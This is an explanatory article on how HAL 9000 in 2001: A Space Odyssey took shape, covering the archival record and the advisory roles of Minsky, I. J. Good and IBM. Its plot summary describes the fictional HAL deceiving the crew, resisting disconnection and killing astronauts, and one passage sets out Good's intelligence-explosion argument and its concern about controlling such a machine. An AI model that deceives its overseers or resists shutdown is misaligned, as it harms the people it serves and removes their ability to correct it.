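# The technical advisers behind HAL 9000: Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and IBM in 2001: A Space Odyssey

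## How 2001 was made and what HAL does in it

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film that Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke. It opened in April 1968, and Clarke's novel of the same name followed in July. The story runs from prehistoric apes to a voyage to Jupiter. Its best-known character is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery, talks with the crew and kills four of the five astronauts aboard. Kubrick wanted specialists to find the film's future believable, so he and his staff consulted rocket engineers, manufacturers and people who worked on computers. Their advisers on computers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research in the United States, the British mathematician I. J. Good, and IBM.

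The advisers' involvement with HAL is hard to establish because the evidence varies so much in quality. The best evidence is the production's own letters, memos and dated script drafts, many of which are now in the Kubrick Archive at the University of the Arts London. Participants also left recollections, some of them decades later. Many other claims appear in publicity, reviews and obituaries without a source.

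### From Kubrick's letter to the release

Kubrick wrote to Clarke at the end of March 1964, two months after the release of his nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove*, to propose "the proverbial 'really good' science-fiction movie". In the letter, reproduced in the British Film Institute's (BFI) *The letter from Stanley Kubrick that started 2001*, he listed three interests: the reasons for believing in intelligent life beyond Earth, the impact its discovery would have, and a space probe that would land on the Moon and Mars. Clarke replied from Ceylon on 8 April and the two men met in New York on 22 April. By then, Clarke recalled in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, he had searched his published stories for a starting point and picked "The Sentinel", a short piece from 1948 about an alien object on the Moon. Kubrick had not listed a computer among his interests and "The Sentinel" has no thinking machine,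 so HAL came in only while the two were writing.

Kubrick disliked the screenplay as a form and suggested that he and Clarke write a complete novel first and base the script on it. But Warner Brothers' production notes for *2001* (2001) quote Clarke's recollection that towards the end they were writing both at once, "with feedback in both directions", and that parts of the novel got their final revision only after the two had seen footage from the shoot. The novel is therefore neither the source of the film nor a novelisation of the finished film, and where the two differ over HAL, neither can automatically be used to correct the other.

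The firmest dates come from the film scholar Nathan Abrams, who worked through the Kubrick Archive. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) also interprets HAL through Kubrick's Jewish background, but its chronology rests on dated documents and does not depend on that interpretation. In February 1965 Kubrick and Clarke submitted a treatment, a prose version of the story, to MGM under the title *Journey Beyond the Stars*. MGM agreed to finance the film, reportedly with $5 million. The first full screenplay is dated 6 July 1965. The archive lists it as the "Athena Screenplay" because the ship's computer, which was to speak with a woman's voice, was then named Athena after the Greek goddess of wisdom.

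On 4 October 1965 Kubrick wrote to his assistant Roger Caras: "Acknowledge criticism of name 'Athena'. We plan to change it." It is unclear who had criticised the name. The next set of drafts in the archive begins on the same day, so the change was under way about two months before filming began.

Shooting ran from December 1965 to July 1966, mostly at MGM's studio at Borehamwood, north of London. The special effects then took almost two more years. From November 1967, Kubrick cut much of what would have explained the story: a voice-over narration, a ten-minute prologue of interviews with scientists and theologians, and a good part of the dialogue. The film premiered in Washington on 2 April 1968, and a few days later Kubrick cut another nineteen minutes.

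Kubrick and Clarke are both named on the screenplay, but archival scholars attribute most of the late work on HAL to Kubrick. One set of drafts, called the "Other HAL Screenplay" in the archive, runs from October 1965 to February 1966. It bears both names, but Abrams judges that Kubrick wrote most of it alone. He quotes the historians James Chapman and Nicholas Cull, who concluded from the correspondence that Kubrick was driving the changes by this stage while Clarke "was becoming sidelined". Kubrick described HAL in these drafts as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure".

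This is an inference from letters and drafts, and it covers only a few months. It doesn't establish who first thought of giving the ship a mind, in 1964 or early 1965. Someone writing alone could also have used other people's ideas. Michael Benson, who published a history of the production in 2018, told Science Friday in *50 Years Ago* (2018) that there was never a final script and that Kubrick rewrote scenes the night before he shot them. The programme's host added that Gary Lockwood, one of the two lead actors, had come up with a plot device at the centre of the film. HAL's lines changed too. On the set, Kubrick sometimes read them over a loudspeaker in his Bronx accent for the actors to answer. Later he had them rewritten, and the Canadian actor Douglas Rain recorded them. An adviser could have suggested something at almost any point without the suggestion being written down.

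### HAL's name, abilities and crimes

Clarke spelled out the computer's name in chapter 16 of the novel. HAL, as Gizmodo quotes him, "stands for Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer". An algorithm is an exact step-by-step procedure for a task. Long division is one: whoever follows the steps correctly gets the right answer. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often finds a good answer but does not guarantee one. Chess shows why a programmer might want both. A procedure that followed every possible line of play to the end would choose perfectly, but the number of lines is so vast that no machine could finish. A practical program therefore looks a limited number of moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches by rules of thumb, for instance that a queen is worth more than a rook. (Whether the three letters also point to IBM, whose initials each stand one place further on in the alphabet,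 is a separate dispute.)

MGM's *Background Information on "2001"* (1968), a campaign book for cinema owners, presented HAL as a machine that could do most of what a human brain does, but "with incalculably greater speed and reliability". On screen he holds relaxed conversations, gives a television interview and comments on an astronaut's drawings. He sees through red-lit lenses placed around the ship. He also beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess, in a position that Kubrick took from a 1910 game between Roesch and Schlage. In Clarke's novel, HAL could win every game, but that would be bad for morale, so his programmers had set him to win only half, and the crew "pretended not to know this".

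HAL also controls the ship's navigation, life support, doors and pods (small one-man craft), and he uses that control to carry out the killings.

Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake on the voyage, and three more lie in artificial hibernation. The trouble starts during a conversation in which HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. HAL breaks off to report that a part in the antenna linking Discovery to Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman brings the part in, but he and Poole find nothing wrong with it. Mission Control reports that an identical 9000 computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back and waiting for it to fail.

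Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect his higher functions if he turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to replace the part, HAL uses the pod to kill him, so the test never takes place. In *Filming 2001*, an article for the trade magazine *American Cinematographer*, Lightman (1968) called the fault report "an error in mechanical judgment". Most viewers take it that way, and the evidence in the film favours that reading but does not prove it.

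HAL next switches off the life support of the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman, who has gone out after Poole's body, back into the ship. Bowman, without a helmet, blasts himself through the vacuum into an airlock, climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one by one. HAL argues, apologises, says he is afraid, and finally sings an old song as his mind fails. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns from it that the real purpose of the voyage is to follow a radio signal that an alien monolith on the Moon had sent towards Jupiter. Until then, HAL had been the only one awake on the ship who knew this.

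### Two accounts of the breakdown

Nobody in the film explains why HAL kills. He tells Bowman that the mission is too important to be put at risk, and that he knows about the plan to disconnect him. Viewers also have his question about rumours, which comes seconds before the fault report, and the briefing, which shows that he was keeping a secret. They could conclude that HAL kills to protect the mission, that he kills to stay alive, or that he has simply broken down. Lightman took the second view when he wrote of a "self-preservative frenzy". Kubrick wanted the question left open. In a 1968 interview with *Playboy*, which Abrams quotes, he refused to supply "a verbal road map" to the film, and his removal of the narration also kept the question open.

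Clarke explains HAL's breakdown in chapter 27 of the novel. HAL exists to carry out his mission and to handle information without error, but his orders require him to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, the two people he works with every day. According to the study guide LitCharts, the conflict between "truth and the concealment of truth" wears on him until he makes mistakes. The first mistake fittingly concerns the antenna, since Mission Control checks his performance over that link. He might still have coped, but the threat of disconnection drives him to murder because he has never slept and can only understand being disconnected as death.

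In the novel, the people who gave HAL two conflicting orders are at fault. This explanation is Clarke's. Kubrick chose to leave it out of the film, though the film is compatible with it and the late briefing hints at it. Both men saw HAL's failure as a mental breakdown rather than a mechanical fault. According to Abrams, the novel and drafts of the screenplay both describe HAL as "neurotic" and "hypochondriac".

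### The experts and the go-betweens

The chief technical adviser was Frederick Ordway, a friend of Clarke's and an engineer who had worked with the rocket designer Wernher von Braun at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. According to Warner Brothers' notes, written 36 years later, Clarke described the project to Ordway and the NASA artist Harry Lange over drinks in New York in late January 1965, and Kubrick telephoned with an offer before the pair could find a taxi. The story sounds like a polished studio anecdote, but if the month is right, Kubrick had his main adviser before MGM agreed to finance the film and five months before the first full screenplay.

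Ordway interviewed scientists and engineers, collected drawings from companies and universities, and brought specialists to the set, according to Universe Today's *Finding "The Lost Science" of 2001*, which draws on a book based on the papers he left. He also kept a diary of the team's meetings. In *Book Review*, which covers Ordway's own book on the film, Spitzmiller (2015) notes that these meetings often led to script changes, after which the builders had to alter the props. The same review lists General Electric, Honeywell, Bell Laboratories and the appliance maker Whirlpool, which worked on the food, among the companies that helped. Warner Brothers also lists Boeing, Grumman and IBM.

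Caras, vice-president of Kubrick's production company, handled relations with these firms. A letter Ordway sent him on 20 August 1965 shows how they divided the work. Ordway passed on Kubrick's reaction to a design from IBM and added that he had technical questions of his own for IBM.

In the 1968 campaign book, MGM told cinema owners that computers talk in the film because leading experts in the United States and England, whom it did not name, had assured Kubrick that real computers would by 2001. Lightman, who put the number of technical experts at more than thirty, called the film an accurate forecast "with the possible exception of an 'uptight' computer".

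In 1965 Con Pederson, who worked on the film's effects, sent Kubrick a telegram about the design of the computer, then called Athena. The Museum of the Moving Image has the telegram in its collection and quotes it in *The Design of HAL 9000*. Pederson had followed up suggestions from Max Palevsky, head of the computer maker Scientific Data Systems, and concluded that within about a decade computers would shrink to "little featureless magic boxes". He recommended drawing the machine with "elegant simplicity". The plain panel with a single lens fits that advice, but the room-sized memory that Bowman climbs into does not. Accounts of who shaped HAL seldom mention Palevsky, though his influence is better documented than many claims about more famous people.

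Ordway specialised in rockets and could not tell Kubrick how a thinking machine would talk. On 22 September 1965, eleven weeks after the date on the Athena screenplay, Kubrick sent Caras a memo, which BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces. "We are badly in need of a mad computer expert," he wrote. He wanted someone who could stay close at hand and advise on dialogue and jargon, and he asked whether IBM could lend a person from its English staff. Twelve days later he told Caras that the name Athena would be dropped, and the drafts that turned the computer into HAL began.

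## What Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good contributed

Later writers have mostly cast one of two men as the "mad computer expert" Kubrick was looking for in September 1965.

After Marvin Minsky's death in 2016, David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, wrote that, Kubrick and Clarke aside, "no one had more influence on the look, the vision for computing". *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), a collection of essays on the technology in the film, includes an interview with Minsky. Stork has a good case, because Minsky led one of the few laboratories that worked on intelligent machines, he spent time on the set, and *The New Yorker* named him as a consultant while Kubrick was still making the film.

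Archivists at Virginia Tech, the American university that keeps I. J. Good's papers, write that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". In 1965 Good published an argument that people might build a machine far cleverer than themselves and would then need its help to control it. He was then working at Oxford, within easy reach of the studio, which he visited. A film from those years about a computer that turns on its crew could well look like his idea.

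On a third view, Kubrick created HAL himself and used experts to check the background. The drafts of late 1965 and early 1966 support this view, since he seems to have written most of them alone. So does Jeremy Bernstein's profile of Kubrick in *The New Yorker*, which the blog Afflictor excerpts. Kubrick reckoned that he and Clarke would put about 2,400 hours into the script. He rewrote scenes in a trailer on the set and took ideas for dialogue from his actors. He also had thirty-five artists and designers, more than twenty-five effects people and a staff of scientific advisers, so he can't have given any one consultant much time.

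### Minsky at the studio

Minsky (1927–2016) trained as a mathematician. In 1956 he helped organise the workshop at Dartmouth College where the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1957 and, according to PBS NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, co-founded its AI laboratory two years later. When Bernstein wrote about him in 1966, Minsky was building a robot that could catch a ball.

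In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories video filmed in January 2011, Minsky, then 83, recalls that Kubrick "just turned up" one day to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick hoped to use a lot of them in the film and was visiting places that had them, including MIT, the Livermore laboratory and the University of Utah. He eventually decided that animators did it better, and artists drew the flickering displays on the ship's screens by hand. Kubrick was also curious about artificial intelligence. Minsky adds that Clarke had been interested in it all along and that it "was woven into the story", but he doesn't claim to have put it there himself.

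Kubrick then invited Minsky to the studio, where he stayed for about three days. Minsky turned down a game of chess because he did not play well. The two men talked a great deal, but Minsky recalled that Kubrick "didn't tell me anything about the story exactly". Kubrick wanted to get the background right. For example, Minsky remembered being asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001, and answering that they would articulate well but probably not understand much of what they said.

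In a second clip, *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky says more bluntly that Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", so all he knew about HAL was that the film would have an intelligent machine. In a third, *I created part of "2001: A Space Odyssey"* (Minsky, 2011), he says that Kubrick did tell him "something about what was happening in the movie". Minsky responded by drawing the mechanical hands that reach out of the space pod on the back of an envelope. He says they are "exactly the ones he [Kubrick] built".

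These statements are consistent if Kubrick described a scene or a piece of equipment without revealing the story. Minsky's most specific claim is about the hands, and it is plausible because he was trying to make a robot catch a ball and had thought hard about mechanical hands. If he is right, he designed part of the craft that HAL uses to kill Poole. But the only evidence is Minsky's own account, given some 45 years later, and any of Kubrick's thirty-five artists and designers could have come up with the same shape.

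Minsky also remembered a preview in a small theatre where Kubrick showed a picture of a lunar crater with a black tetrahedron, a pyramid on a triangular base, in it. The finished film has a slab instead. A visitor asked what shape it was, and Kubrick scrapped the tetrahedron because he didn't want anything in the film that people would not understand. Minsky, a mathematician, found it bizarre that anyone could fail to recognise a tetrahedron.

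Going by this story, Minsky must have visited before Kubrick settled on the slab. But he also told Stork that a wrench fell from the top of the rotating set of Discovery's interior and almost killed him, so the set must already have been standing. If both memories are accurate and come from the same three-day visit, it probably took place close to the start of shooting in December 1965. By then the script had included a talking computer for the ship for about five months. Minsky didn't say when Kubrick first called on him, which could have been much earlier.

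The interview in Stork's book, "Scientist on the Set", dates from the 1990s, which is closer to the events but still about thirty years after them. In his introduction to the book, *HAL Origins*, Stork draws on Minsky for the near-fatal accident and for why nobody had yet built a HAL, but neither concerns who invented HAL's character. Stork's memory is also imperfect, since in the obituary he says he had long talks with Minsky "around 1999" while working on a book that had appeared by 1998.

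Stork says that Kubrick mainly asked Minsky what future computers might look like. Science & Film's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000* reports, without citing a source, that Minsky said a computer that could talk intelligently would consist of many black boxes. This advice is similar to the "magic boxes" in Con Pederson's 1965 telegram. Minsky may well have said the same thing, but he can't have sole credit for it.

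The best evidence on Minsky comes from Bernstein, a physicist who shared Kubrick's love of chess. Popova (2013) recounts in *November 27, 1965* that Bernstein recorded a long interview with Kubrick on that day. His profile came out in November 1966, when much of the effects work was still to be done. He reported that Kubrick had wanted to learn from Minsky whether the things "he was planning to have his computers do" were likely by 2001, and was pleased to hear that they were. On this account, Kubrick already had his plans when he consulted Minsky. Bernstein presumably got the story from Kubrick, who had good reason to present the ideas as his own, but Minsky, who had no such reason, gave much the same account in 2011.

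Bernstein reports that Minsky gave a hopeful answer, while Minsky remembered giving a cautious one and remarked with some satisfaction that it had turned out to be true. Minsky was telling the story in 2011, when he knew how things had gone, so Bernstein's account is the safer guide on this point. If Minsky did doubt that computers would understand what they said, Kubrick ignored him, because HAL understands what it says.

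None of this suggests that Minsky shaped what HAL does. Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he could not have planned the secret orders, the false fault report or the murders. He could have influenced HAL's abilities and appearance, and Kubrick may have taken more from three days of talk than Minsky realised. Minsky gave the credit to Kubrick. The BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Minsky praised him in 2014 for "a very sensitive treatment of speculations about the future".

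### Good and the ultraintelligent machine

Good (1916–2009) was born in London and trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge. In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher. He later used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, against a German army teleprinter cipher. In *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, Zabell (2023) traces much of his later work in statistics to those years. Officially, Good had spent the war in the Foreign Office, and he did not reveal his codebreaking work until 1976. Kubrick is therefore unlikely to have known that he was talking to Turing's former assistant, although later accounts of Good's life often mention Turing and HAL together.

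Kubrick could have known that Good liked to speculate. In 1962 Good had edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called "partly-baked ideas". From 1964 to 1967 he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, jointly with the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and worked there partly on chess programming.

In the best-known argument of his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer and could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines go on producing better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The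 first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines follows mostly from his definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at engineering, and hardly anyone would deny that engineering is intellectual. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to accept. Outdoing human designers might produce only one better machine, but a runaway requires each generation to improve on the last by enough to sustain the process. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could level off. Good's proviso is the strangest part of the argument because he expects the machine itself to explain how people should control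 it, which makes their safety depend on its cooperation.

Good had held these ideas for some years. IBM had hired him for a few weeks around 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He lectured at the company's research centre in June 1959, and the printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), already describes the "explosion". Stafforini quotes the passage, in which Good said that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

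The 1965 paper also discussed how to build such a machine. Good told David Banks, a fellow statistician, that he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to produce intelligence. He suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which would save an enormous amount of wiring, and the network would learn if the signals changed in strength with use. (Clarke's novel names Good and Minsky together in a passage on neural networks, so Clarke at least knew of his work.)

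### What Good told the production

Good had some contact with the film. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) includes a photograph of him with Ordway, the chief technical adviser, at the Borehamwood studio during production.

Accounts of what Good did there are thin. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues. This is hard to reconcile with the photograph and with the fact that Kubrick was making the film in England. A biography from the University of St Andrews reports only that he advised Kubrick. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* adds that the advice concerned computing and artificial intelligence. The historian Paul Ceruzzi (2022) went further in a message to a mailing list, writing that Good's ideas "found their way into" the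 film. None of these accounts gives a source.

Good's own statements are little help in establishing what he contributed to the film. He did not mention Kubrick when he talked to Banks about the 1965 paper and his Oxford years, which were also the years of the film. His curriculum vitae, Good (2004), lists a few weeks' consulting for IBM, the rediscovery of irrational numbers at the age of nine and a place in *The Hundred Most Intriguing People of 2002*, but leaves out *2001*. The psychologist and computer scientist Christopher Evans interviewed him for the magazine *Omni*, in Evans (1979), *I. J. Good*. The Virginia Tech archivists' list of the subjects they covered includes precognition, chess computers, extraterrestrials and ultraintelligent machines, but not Kubrick. The archivists also mention nothing from the production when they describe Good's papers, which consist of 36 bound volumes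 of articles and reviews, a videotape, some correspondence and a collection of partly baked ideas.

None of these sources records what Good told Kubrick. He may have given important advice and not mentioned it later, since the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes a man whom one had to "pry" for his own contributions. But his CV includes so many small distinctions that it would probably also have included a long engagement on a famous film.

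Kubrick wanted scientists to discuss the film's themes on camera in a prologue, which he later cut. Loranger (2018), in *Genèse d'un film culte*, reports that Kubrick sent Caras questions about artificial intelligence, the future of computers and life in space, and that Caras filmed 21 people in 1966. Good was one of them. The footage is lost, as Hunt (2006) explains in *Are We Alone?*, but transcripts survive. Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin published them in 2005, and Poole, in *Myth of Progress*, says the originals are in the Kubrick Archive.

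In *2001: The secrets of Kubrick's classic*, written for *The Independent*, Barnes (2005) described the interviews. Good suggested that telepathy might be the next stage in human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. Asked about this almost forty years later, he stood by it, saying that his Windows 98 computer "tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly" and that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human being.

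The idea of a computer with a personality is much closer to HAL than anything in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It is also the only documented link between Good's views and HAL's character, so it matters whether Kubrick got the idea from Good or already had it.

### Resemblance and influence

Good's own field offers a way to judge the archivists' "presumably". Turing and Good weighed evidence at Bletchley with a ratio now called the Bayes factor:

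P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A ratio well above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose the hypothesis is that Good shaped HAL, and the evidence is that the film has an intelligent computer that its makers cannot control. The ratio is then not much above 1. One would expect such a computer almost as much if Good had never met Kubrick as if he had shaped HAL, since stories about creations that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein*.

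The film uses no idea that was peculiar to Good, though one would be much stronger evidence of his influence. HAL does not design better machines or set off an intelligence explosion. He isn't ultraintelligent either, since he appears to misjudge a simple component and one man disconnects him by hand. The closest match is Good's proviso about docility, because HAL refuses to let the crew switch him off. But Good worried about a machine so clever that people would need its help to control it, while Clarke's HAL breaks down because people gave him contradictory orders.

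Judging by the other prologue interviews, Kubrick most likely introduced the idea of machine personality in his questions, and Good was responding to it. Scraps from the Loft reproduces the edited interviews that Jerome Agel printed in his 1970 book on the film, though Good's is not among them. F. C. Durant, an astronautics specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, imagined machines that feel "pain and pleasure" and thought they might then "become upset or have neuroses". Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, talked about the mental diseases of machines and imagined one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. It would be odd for both men to raise machine neurosis unprompted in interviews about life in space. Kubrick had already called HAL "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure" in drafts that end in February 1966, at most a few weeks into the year of the interviews.

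Feinberg also hoped that the superintelligent machine "isn't literally mankind's last invention", which is very nearly Good's phrase from 1965. He went on to discuss machines that improve themselves. Either Kubrick, when he wrote the questions, or Feinberg, in his own reading, had evidently come across Good's argument by 1966. These remarks are the clearest trace of Good's paper in material connected with the production. If Kubrick knew the argument, he chose not to use its central idea.

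Kubrick also felt free to ignore advice he disliked. The physicist Freeman Dyson told the interviewer that he did not believe electronic machinery would go "very much further than it is now", and that only machines made from biological materials might match a human mind. Kubrick kept his electronic computer. The best argument for the third view is that he decided which expert opinions to follow. That doesn't make him the source of every idea, since Clarke had been interested in artificial intelligence for longer and nobody has documented who first proposed a ship with a mind.

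There is also no sign that either adviser stayed close by to help with dialogue and jargon, the job Kubrick had described to Caras. Minsky came for three days, and Good left a photograph and a transcript. Kubrick had first thought of IBM for that job.

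## IBM's part in the production and the dispute over HAL's name

International Business Machines (IBM) had been connected with the film for at least two months when Kubrick asked it for an expert in September 1965. It was then by far the largest computer manufacturer, and Kubrick had dealt with it before. In a January 1963 memo that Abrams found in the Kubrick Archive, the production manager of *Dr. Strangelove* insisted that someone from IBM be present to run the company's equipment.

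### A computer with people inside it

IBM's designs for the ship's computer came from Eliot Noyes, an industrial designer with his own firm who worked regularly for IBM. The Museum of the Moving Image's *Graphic Films and the Inception of 2001* names him, along with Minsky, among the people Kubrick consulted. Someone in Noyes's office typed a list of what the computer would have to do, under the heading "IBM Movie: Discovery Computer". The list is now in the Computer History Museum's *IBM Movie* (2010), and the museum's *Description of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer design* dates it to 20 July 1965, two weeks after the first full screenplay.

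The computer was still called Athena, and Bowman was the only one of the six crew members awake for most of the voyage. Athena was to monitor the air, the temperature, radiation, leaks in the hull and the crew's metabolism, and to help revive the sleepers. It would also navigate, control the flight, keep a log, show films, and play chess and word games. Bowman would give it spoken orders, and it would reply through a speech synthesizer.

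The typist put page numbers beside some of these functions and guessed at others. The computer "probably keeps time", and its high-speed printer "probably is electronic". People make notes like these when reading a script to work out what to draw. The Computer History Museum's *Background document describing design concepts*, which also comes from Noyes's office, refers to a story by Clarke as a source. Chess, conversation and control of the life support were therefore probably in the script before IBM's designers began. Nothing on the list concerns a breakdown, though the designers may not have needed to know about one.

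IBM may have influenced the design of the "brain room", the red-lit chamber where Bowman disconnects HAL. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of Michael Benson's history of the production, Noyes told Kubrick that the crew had to be able to move around inside the computer. Kubrick thought this absurd at first, but later turned the idea into the brain room. The summary wrongly places Noyes at Bell Laboratories, so it would be poor evidence by itself, but drawings support its main point. The Computer History Museum's *Design drawing of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer*, from 20 July 1965, shows a command post inside the computer, and the museum also has a cutaway view from the same day.

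In Noyes's version, the crew would have worked inside Athena, whereas in the film they live outside HAL's memory and Bowman enters it only to shut HAL down. Noyes's office supplied the idea of a computer that a person could climb into, but nothing in its drawings suggests that someone would go inside to shut it down.

Ordway wrote to Caras on 20 August that Kubrick wanted to go ahead with IBM but plan on "something less complex than they presented". Kubrick wanted IBM to design a computer room with input and output devices that the actors could use in action scenes, and Ordway typed the word "hardware" three times to get this across. Abrams quotes a German exhibition catalogue in which Bernd Eichhorn wrote that Kubrick rejected IBM's design. Going by Ordway's letter, that is too strong, since Kubrick still wanted a room, but a simpler one.

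The room-sized computer went against Con Pederson's forecast that computers would be tiny, but IBM's large machines already filled rooms in 1965, so the idea needed no special inspiration. The Museum of the Moving Image suggests that Kubrick also had in mind the IBM pavilion at the 1964 New York World's Fair, which Charles and Ray Eames had designed. Kubrick went to the fair, but the museum is only guessing that he saw the pavilion. Noyes is a more likely source because his office made drawings of people inside the film's computer, and Kubrick was commenting on IBM's proposals a month later.

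### Equipment, and an expert who may never have come

IBM also helped with smaller things. A progress report of 2 September 1965 on British companies mentions an IBM 1052, a keyboard and printer for operating a large computer. Abrams presumes the production wanted it for HAL. Noyes's office made a prototype of a small computer worn on the wrist, which the Computer History Museum's *Miniterminal prototype* describes as a remote accessory for the ship's computer. The spacesuits in the finished film have a panel on the wrist.

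On 15 December, two weeks before filming began, Caras wrote to Joseph Kern, "We are working with IBM, of course", and said the production was using the company's technical assistance. Abrams connects this assistance with the newspad, the flat electronic screen on which the astronauts follow the news. Noyes's July list had already included electronically printed newspapers, but as something Athena would provide, so IBM may have contributed the newspad's form but not the idea.

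Wolfram (2018), in *Learning about the Future from 2001*, identified the lettering on many of the ship's displays as Manifold, a typeface for the IBM Selectric typewriter. Many offices had a Selectric, so the typeface is no evidence that IBM helped with the displays.

There is less evidence about the "mad computer expert". In his memo of 22 September, as transcribed by the BFI, Kubrick asked for a part-time adviser with "his eye on the future of computers" and not a "stick-in-the-mud". Abrams quotes the request but no reply. Worldcrunch reports that IBM scientists advised Kubrick on artificial intelligence, but it doesn't name a scientist or a source. IBM may well have sent someone, but no name is known. Because it is uncertain whether this adviser existed, HAL's dialogue cannot be credited to them.

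### "IBM and the nervous computer"

Kubrick began to worry about IBM on 31 August 1966, about a month after he finished shooting with the actors. He asked Caras exactly how things stood and whether the company knew that "one of the main themes of the story is a psychotic computer". He did not want to get anyone into trouble or leave IBM feeling "swindled".

Caras answered on 13 September under the heading "IBM and the nervous computer". He had explained the change in the script to IBM "at great length" some time before. That day he had also telephoned C. C. Hollister, IBM's director of public relations, and told him that HAL "actually causes human deaths". Caras had assured Hollister that the film never linked the name IBM with equipment failure and that HAL was "obviously not an IBM machine".

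IBM had no objection on those terms, and was even willing to accept a screen credit. Printed versions of the letter differ here. In Abrams's version, IBM agrees to a credit for the "advertising companies". Giant Freakin Robot's *Stanley Kubrick Was Worried 2001* has "advising companies" and keeps a typing error, "quipment", which suggests that someone copied it directly from the original. Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* shows images of both letters, which the Los Angeles County Museum of Art has exhibited.

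The word in the letter must be "advising", because IBM was an adviser and the rest of the letter is about how to credit advice. IBM wanted its name "buried in a list with others". According to CinemaBlend's *Letter Reveals Why Kubrick Worried About Offending IBM*, the company's condition was that the film must not list it as "technical advisor for the computer". IBM was happy for people to know it had helped with the film, but did not want to be connected with HAL.

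Caras's phrase "the change in the script" also helps to explain why Kubrick was worried. Noyes's office had worked from a script about Athena, whom the film historian Christopher Frayling calls "friendly" in an article reprinted by Scraps from the Loft. In August 1965, Ordway was already writing of "major plot changes". IBM had apparently agreed to help with a useful machine and then learned that the machine would murder the crew, though Caras says the company took the news calmly.

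Later writers tell a more dramatic story. Abrams repeats a claim from David Hughes's *The Complete Kubrick* (2000) that IBM demanded the removal of its logos from Discovery's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. Fehlinger (2001), in *HAL and IBM*, repeats a claim from a fan's website that IBM withdrew its support because a murderous computer was bad publicity for the whole industry. Neither Abrams nor Fehlinger cites a document from the 1960s for these claims.

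Jennings, in *Was the Name of "HAL" in 2001 a Secret Salute to IBM?*, counts two IBM logos that remain in the film, one in the cockpit of the Pan Am spaceplane and the other on the wrist panel of the suits worn aboard Discovery. The wrist logo counts against Hughes's account, although a suit is not an instrument panel. A milder version of his story could still be true. Caras had spoken to IBM at least once before September 1966, and the company could have asked him then to keep its name off the equipment HAL controls, which would fit Caras's assurance to Hollister. But if IBM had made the demand after September, Kubrick would have had to alter footage he had already shot.

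The warning to employees is harder to believe. IBM would presumably have issued it around the film's release in 1968, a year and a half after telling Caras that it was content. Executives may have changed their minds when they saw the film. But the earliest known mention of the letter shift in print was in one of IBM's own magazines, which would be surprising if the company wanted its staff to ignore the film.

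### The letter shift and the denials

According to Jennings, that person was John Roycroft of London, who wrote to the magazine *IBM in Britain* soon after the film came out. He had noticed that moving each letter of HAL one place forward in the alphabet gives IBM. Martin Gardner repeated the discovery in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*, and it spread from there.

Clarke denied the story for the rest of his life. He wrote to *Scientific American* the next month. In *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM*, he complained that somebody spotted the shift "about once a week". IBM had given the film a good deal of help, he wrote, and he and Kubrick "would have changed the name had we spotted the coincidence". In his 1982 novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, dismisses the story as "Utter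 nonsense!" and adds that half his colleagues came from IBM. Ron Fish, a manager at Lockheed Martin, quoted this exchange to correct a trade magazine that had repeated the story in 2001. He also cited Clarke's denial in the foreword to *HAL's Legacy*.

Clarke's four denials all rest on his word alone, and he may not have known whether the name was a deliberate reference to IBM. Jennings reports that Clarke gave Kubrick sole responsibility for naming HAL. If so, Clarke could truthfully say that he had never noticed the shift, but he could vouch for Kubrick's intentions only by trusting him.

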